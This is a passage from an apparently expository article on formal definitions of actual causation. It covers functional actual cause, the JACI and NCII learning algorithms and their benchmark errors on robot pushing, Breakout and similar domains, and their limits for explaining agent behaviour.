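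### Grouping states by what matters in them

Chuck and colleagues build their definition, functional actual cause, on context-specific independence. They sort all possible states into groups and give each group a list of variables, X. Whenever two states in a group have the same values for the listed variables, they must also have the same outcome:

f(s_X, s_C) = f(s′_X, s′_C) for all s and s′ in the group with s_X = s′_X

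Here f gives the outcome in a fixed context, and C stands for the variables not on the list. A group that meets this condition is an invariant preimage of the outcome with respect to X. In the block example, one group lists only the robot's position and contains the states where the obstacle is out of the way. The other lists both positions and contains the states where the obstacle interferes.

An event X = x is a functional actual cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

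- X = x and the outcome both happened.
- Some other value of X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with a witness set held at its actual values.
- The actual state belongs to the group whose list is X. This is functional sufficiency.
- The grouping as a whole has the lowest possible cost, which is the number of states in each group times the number of variables on its list, added up over all groups.

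With the obstacle at 20, the actual state belongs to the group that lists only the robot, so the obstacle isn't a cause, even though it passes the but-for test. If the obstacle were in front of the block, the state would belong to the other group, and the obstacle would be part of the cause.

A stricter condition, which Beckers calls direct sufficiency, requires the outcome to stay the same whatever values the other variables take. The robot's position is not directly sufficient, because some obstacle positions would stop the block. Functional sufficiency compares only states within a group, so whether it holds depends heavily on how one groups the states.

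### Twelve states

A smaller example shows how the cost determines this. A mover at position 0, 1, 2 or 3 tries to take one step to the right. An obstacle at position 0, 1 or 2 stops the mover if the obstacle is directly ahead. The table gives the mover's final position.

| Mover starts at | Obstacle at 0 | Obstacle at 1 | Obstacle at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 (blocked) | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 (blocked) |
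| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Chuck and colleagues searched every possible grouping by computer. The grouping they found lists only the mover as a cause in the ten free states and both variables in the two blocked states, for a total of 10 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 14 causes. Listing both variables in every state would give 24. The modified HP definition gives 18 rather than 24 because no obstacle position can stop a mover that starts at 2 or 3. The new definition reduces the 18 to 14 by removing the obstacle as a cause in the four states where it could have blocked the mover but didn't.

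The mover starts at 0 in three states. It moves in two of them (the free states) and stays in one (the blocked state). A group that lists only the mover can't contain both kinds of state, because they have the same mover position but different outcomes. If it contains the two free states, the total for the row is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If it contains the blocked state instead, the total is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Choosing the smaller total therefore gives the more common result the shorter list and makes the obstacle a cause only in the exceptional state, without anyone having to rank worlds.

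But the four conditions allow a cost lower than 14. If the two blocked states list only the obstacle, the cost falls to 12, one variable for each state. The necessity condition holds because moving the obstacle would free the mover. The invariance condition also holds, because the group's two states have different obstacle positions and there is nothing to compare. The mover's position is no longer listed, but anyone who knows that the obstacle is at 1 and that the state is in this group can work out that the mover is at 0.

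An appendix to the paper shows another grouping with a cost of 12, and it gives odd results. Under this grouping, the obstacle is the only cause identified in three states where the mover moves freely, and the mover is the only cause identified in one state where it is blocked.

To exclude such groupings, Chuck and colleagues add a condition called α₀-sufficiency. Keep X at its actual value, try every value of the other variables, and count how often the outcome changes. The share must not exceed a threshold, α₀. With the obstacle at 1, a different starting point would have changed the blocked mover's final position in three cases out of four. With the obstacle at 2, it would have done so in two out of four. If X is the mover's position in a free state, the share is at most one in three. The lowest possible cost therefore depends on the threshold:

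| Threshold α₀ | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 18 |
| From 1/3 to just under 1/2 | 14 |
| From 1/2 to just under 3/4 | 13 |
| 3/4 or more | 12 |

Chuck and colleagues don't report their threshold. The condition also fails if the mover's position is in the witness set, because then nothing is left to vary and a cost of 12 is possible again.

They define a matching condition for necessity, under which at least a share α₁ of X's possible values must change the outcome. They didn't need it for their results, but it would have been enough alone in this example. At most one of the obstacle's three positions changes the outcome in the free states, while two do in the blocked states. For the mover, the share is always at least half. A but-for test with a threshold of one half would therefore give the same causes as the grouping with a cost of 14, without any search over groupings. This test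 is close to Probabilistic Causal Impact, which also counts how often changes succeed.

### Ties in the classic cases

Chuck and colleagues also ran the exhaustive search on eight standard examples and report that it agrees with most of the established verdicts. When Suzy and Billy both throw, the cause is always Suzy's throw or her rock hitting the bottle, though more than a dozen groupings tie for best. When either of two conditions is enough for an outcome and both are present, the cause is the two together. The search therefore gives the same answer as the modified HP definition for the robot with a low battery in the rain.

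Ties cause more trouble in another either-or case, where the flowers live on a hot day if the gardener or the Queen waters them. When neither does, two groupings tie, one that makes the gardener's failure to water the cause of the flowers' death and one that makes the Queen's failure the cause. The problem that motivated the definition returns when the Queen has only two options, to water or not. If the model gave her a thousand possible activities, a low α₀ would exclude her, because only one of them would save the flowers.

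Chuck and colleagues suggest weighting states by how likely they are, but the two groupings would still tie on cost. The weighting also wouldn't help with the stubborn robot, which docks only when its battery is low and it is raining. The two conditions tie as causes however rare each is, whereas people tend to pick the rarer one.

These ties also require α₀ to be at least one half when there is no witness set, while the grouping with a cost of 14 requires α₀ to be below one half. The two sets of results therefore seem to come from different settings.

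### Learning which variables matter

A robot's designers rarely have all the equations, and they can't list every state of a continuous world. The algorithm that Chuck and colleagues propose for this situation, Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference or JACI, needs only recorded states and outcomes. It trains two neural networks together:

1. The first receives the whole state and chooses which variables to keep.
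2. The second predicts the outcome from those variables alone, with the rest hidden.

Training looks for the networks that minimise this sum over the recorded states:

Σ (number of variables kept + β × prediction error)

The first term is the cost from the definition, but computed over the states in the data rather than all possible states, so common states count for more. The second term is a proxy for the invariance condition, because if the second network predicts well without a variable, that variable probably made no difference. The number β sets how much accuracy must improve to justify including an extra variable.

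JACI doesn't test necessity. The first network processes each variable with the same weights, which should encourage its choices to depend on the variable's value. Chuck and colleagues decided against generating counterfactual states because an imperfect model would have made training unstable. So although the definition is about interventions, the algorithm never intervenes. If two variables always occur together in the data, it can't identify which of them matters.

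JACI doesn't apply α₀-sufficiency either, so it is open to the trick described for the twelve states. The first network receives the whole state, so the variables it chooses can give the second network information about the ones it hides. This matters less when outcomes are continuous, because a choice among a few variables can't encode an exact position. But the solution that minimises the sum isn't necessarily correct, and Chuck and colleagues accept that the best solution may include some errors in exchange for shorter lists.

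Without careful tuning, training can also collapse because the first network learns to keep nothing or everything, and the second network can't recover from either. To prevent this, Chuck and colleagues train the first network at a tenth of the second's learning rate and adjust the balance between the two terms while predictions are still poor. Results depend significantly on the two learning rates and the penalty for extra variables.

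### Testing JACI

Checking the results requires situations where the right answer is known. Chuck and colleagues created seven domains from random vectors, each with 90,000 states for training and 10,000 for testing. Every variable is a list of numbers, and other variables affect the outcome only when a weighted sum crosses a threshold, so the program that generates the data can be used to determine when they matter. They also used two simple games. In one, a robot pushes a block around obstacles on a plane. The other is a version of Breakout, in which a ball bounces off a paddle and hits bricks. The simulator outputs which objects interact.

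They compared JACI with three methods based on research into local causality. This research looks for the objects that affect one another at a particular moment, so that an agent can explore more efficiently, learn reusable skills or create extra training data. Some of it relies on physical contact. Other work compares predictions of an object's movement with and without information about a second object. The three methods in the comparison each train a network to predict the outcome and then apply a threshold:

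- The gradient method counts a variable as a cause if a tiny change in it would change the prediction enough.
- The attention method counts a variable if the network gives it enough weight when combining its inputs.
- The counterfactual method replaces a variable with random values and checks how much the predictions change.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers about whether a variable was a cause.

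| Domain | JACI | Gradient | Attention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable may matter | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Two may matter separately | 2.6 | 27 | 50 | 42 |
| Three may matter separately | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Three may matter jointly | 2.0 | 17 | 50 | 44 |
| A chain of variables | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| One variable, 20 numbers instead of 4 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 |
| One variable that rarely matters | 0.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
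| Pushing | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

JACI had the lowest average error everywhere, even though the other methods used the threshold that gave them the best results. But the top two methods were nearly tied with 20 numbers per variable, and the gradient method's error in Breakout varied so much between runs that the gap there is uncertain.

The gradient method handles distant obstacles well because moving one slightly has no effect. Its errors rise steeply when several variables may matter, since the same threshold must work for all of them. Chuck and colleagues attribute the counterfactual method's poor results mainly to networks that predict badly for unfamiliar states. Even with better predictions, though, giving a distant obstacle a random new position would sometimes put it in the way, so the method, like the but-for test, would still identify variables that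 could have mattered but didn't.

The error rates for the two games come from test sets in which about half the states contain an interaction. In ordinary play, the robot touches the block less than 10 per cent of the time, and interactions in Breakout occur less than 1 per cent of the time. If one state in ten had an interaction in the pushing game, and JACI missed 13 per cent of interactions and raised false alarms in 13 per cent of the other states, 57 per cent of the causes it reported would be false. In Breakout, with an error rate of 3.6 per cent and one interaction in a hundred states, 79 per cent would be false. An analyst who ran JACI on a full recording would have to check each reported cause.

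The tests also cover only one time step. The candidate causes are the objects' current positions, and the outcome is where the block or ball goes next. Chuck and colleagues note that preemption doesn't arise in such models, so these experiments don't test witness sets. But preemption can arise over a whole run, as with the deleted file.

### Frequency without norms

JACI learns which variables are unnecessary for a prediction in a given state. How readily it drops a variable depends on how many recorded states are similar. This is normality only in the statistical sense, and the statistics depend on where the data come from.

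If two of the obstacle's three positions blocked the mover, instead of one, the drawbacks in the example would be reversed. The mover would be the only cause listed for the blocked states, and the obstacle would be a cause only when it was out of the way. An operator who asked why a robot was stuck would be told about the robot's position and nothing about the crate that has stood in the corridor for months. A normality ranking based on the robot's logs had the same problem with the broken lift sensor.

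In the chatbot example, functional actual cause gives the same answer whether or not the engineer has a duty to shut the chatbot down when it becomes offensive, because the equations and the states are the same. Chuck and colleagues find it counterintuitive that an engineer should be a cause of an offensive message merely because the engineer didn't crash the program. But if the engineer's job is to shut the chatbot down, failing to do so should count as a cause, just as the gardener's failure does. Somebody would have to add that duty to the definition by hand.

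### Where does the saving come from?

The functional actual cause definition shortens the list of causes but doesn't make them easier to compute. The modified HP definition can be checked one state at a time, whereas finding a functional actual cause involves deciding how to group all possible states at once. With ten yes-or-no variables, an exhaustive search under the HP definition checks about 59,000 combinations for one state. An exhaustive search for the optimal grouping covers 1,024 states, each with 1,024 possible lists, which makes about 10³⁰⁸² groupings.

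The saving in computation comes from JACI's approximations, which replace all possible states with a sample, exact invariance with a small prediction error, and the test for necessity with a choice of network design. After training, the first network outputs the causes in a new state in one pass, without searching for witness sets. The definition's one contribution to the saving is that its cost, unlike a partial ranking of worlds, is a sum over states, which is easy to turn into a training objective.

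The approach also assumes that objects mostly don't affect one another. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) checks this against the true dynamics of simulated robots in MuJoCo Playground, a standard set of learning tasks. Variables that never affect one another were rare. Some variables were independent only in certain states, and this independence clustered around events such as contacts. This supports looking for causes state by state, at least in simulated robotics.

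### Imagining an object away

A later paper with several of the same researchers drops the grouping altogether. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call the search for a globally minimal grouping intractable and ask a simpler question: would the target have moved differently if the other object hadn't been there? Object i interacts with object j if its absence changes the probability of what j actually did:

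p(s′_j | s) ≠ p(s′_j | s without i)

This is a but-for test that allows only one alternative, the object's absence. Removing the distant obstacle doesn't change what happens, but removing one that blocks the way does. The NCII algorithm learns a model that can make predictions with any object masked out, then trains a second network to give the test's result directly.

Ideally, the training data include runs in which some objects are missing. The physical simulations had no such runs, so whenever an object moved just as one would predict from its own past, Chuck, Feng and colleagues treated the other objects as if they could have been absent. They compared NCII with JACI and older methods on balanced test sets.

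| Domain | NCII error | JACI error | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4% | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| Kitchen robot | 7.2% | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| Air hockey | 11.3% | 16.9% | 14.3% |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1% | 6.2% | 40.9% |
| Random vectors, six inputs | 25.1% | 27.3% | 31.1% |

JACI did worse than every older method in the comparison with six colliding shapes, so its lead in the 2024 experiments doesn't hold in all domains. Neither algorithm did well with six inputs from random vectors.

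Using absence as the alternative brings back some familiar problems. If two obstacles both block the way, removing either one changes nothing, so NCII's test identifies neither as a cause. An appendix to the 2025 paper defines causes made up of several objects, but the algorithm removes only one object at a time. Absence is also a poor default for background conditions. A block would fall without the table under it, so by this test the table would be a cause at every step. Some variables, such as a battery's charge, have no obvious state of absence. The test would also never count a failure to act as a cause, because the flowers still die if the gardener is removed from the world. It therefore excludes the Queen, but only because it excludes all omissions, including the gardener's.

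Chuck, Feng and colleagues want to train agents rather than explain them. In goal-conditioned learning, an agent practises reaching whatever goal it receives, such as pushing a block to a particular spot. A common technique, hindsight relabelling, treats a failed run as a success by making the block's final position the goal. If the agent never touched the block, it learns that doing nothing works. Their filter, HInt, keeps a relabelled run only if it finds a chain of interactions from the agent's actions to the block.

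Agents trained with HInt needed as little as a quarter of the experience required by other methods. But with learned interactions, the same number of training steps took 1.4 to 2.7 times as long as with ordinary hindsight relabelling.

Such a chain doesn't prove that the action caused the result, as Billy's treatment in hospital showed. Some mistakes of this kind are acceptable when filtering training data, but not when explaining a particular run.

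Wang (2026), in *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*, studies how causal reasoning can help agents learn from less data and avoid relying on spurious correlations. *WhatIf* (2026) is more relevant to explanation because it makes the local causal graph depend on the action. Methods such as JACI describe which objects affected one another in the state that actually occurred, but if the robot had chosen a different action, it might have touched a different object, and other links would have been active. To answer a counterfactual question about a robot arm, *WhatIf* infers the hidden physical conditions from what happened, keeps them fixed, and works out a new graph for the replacement action.
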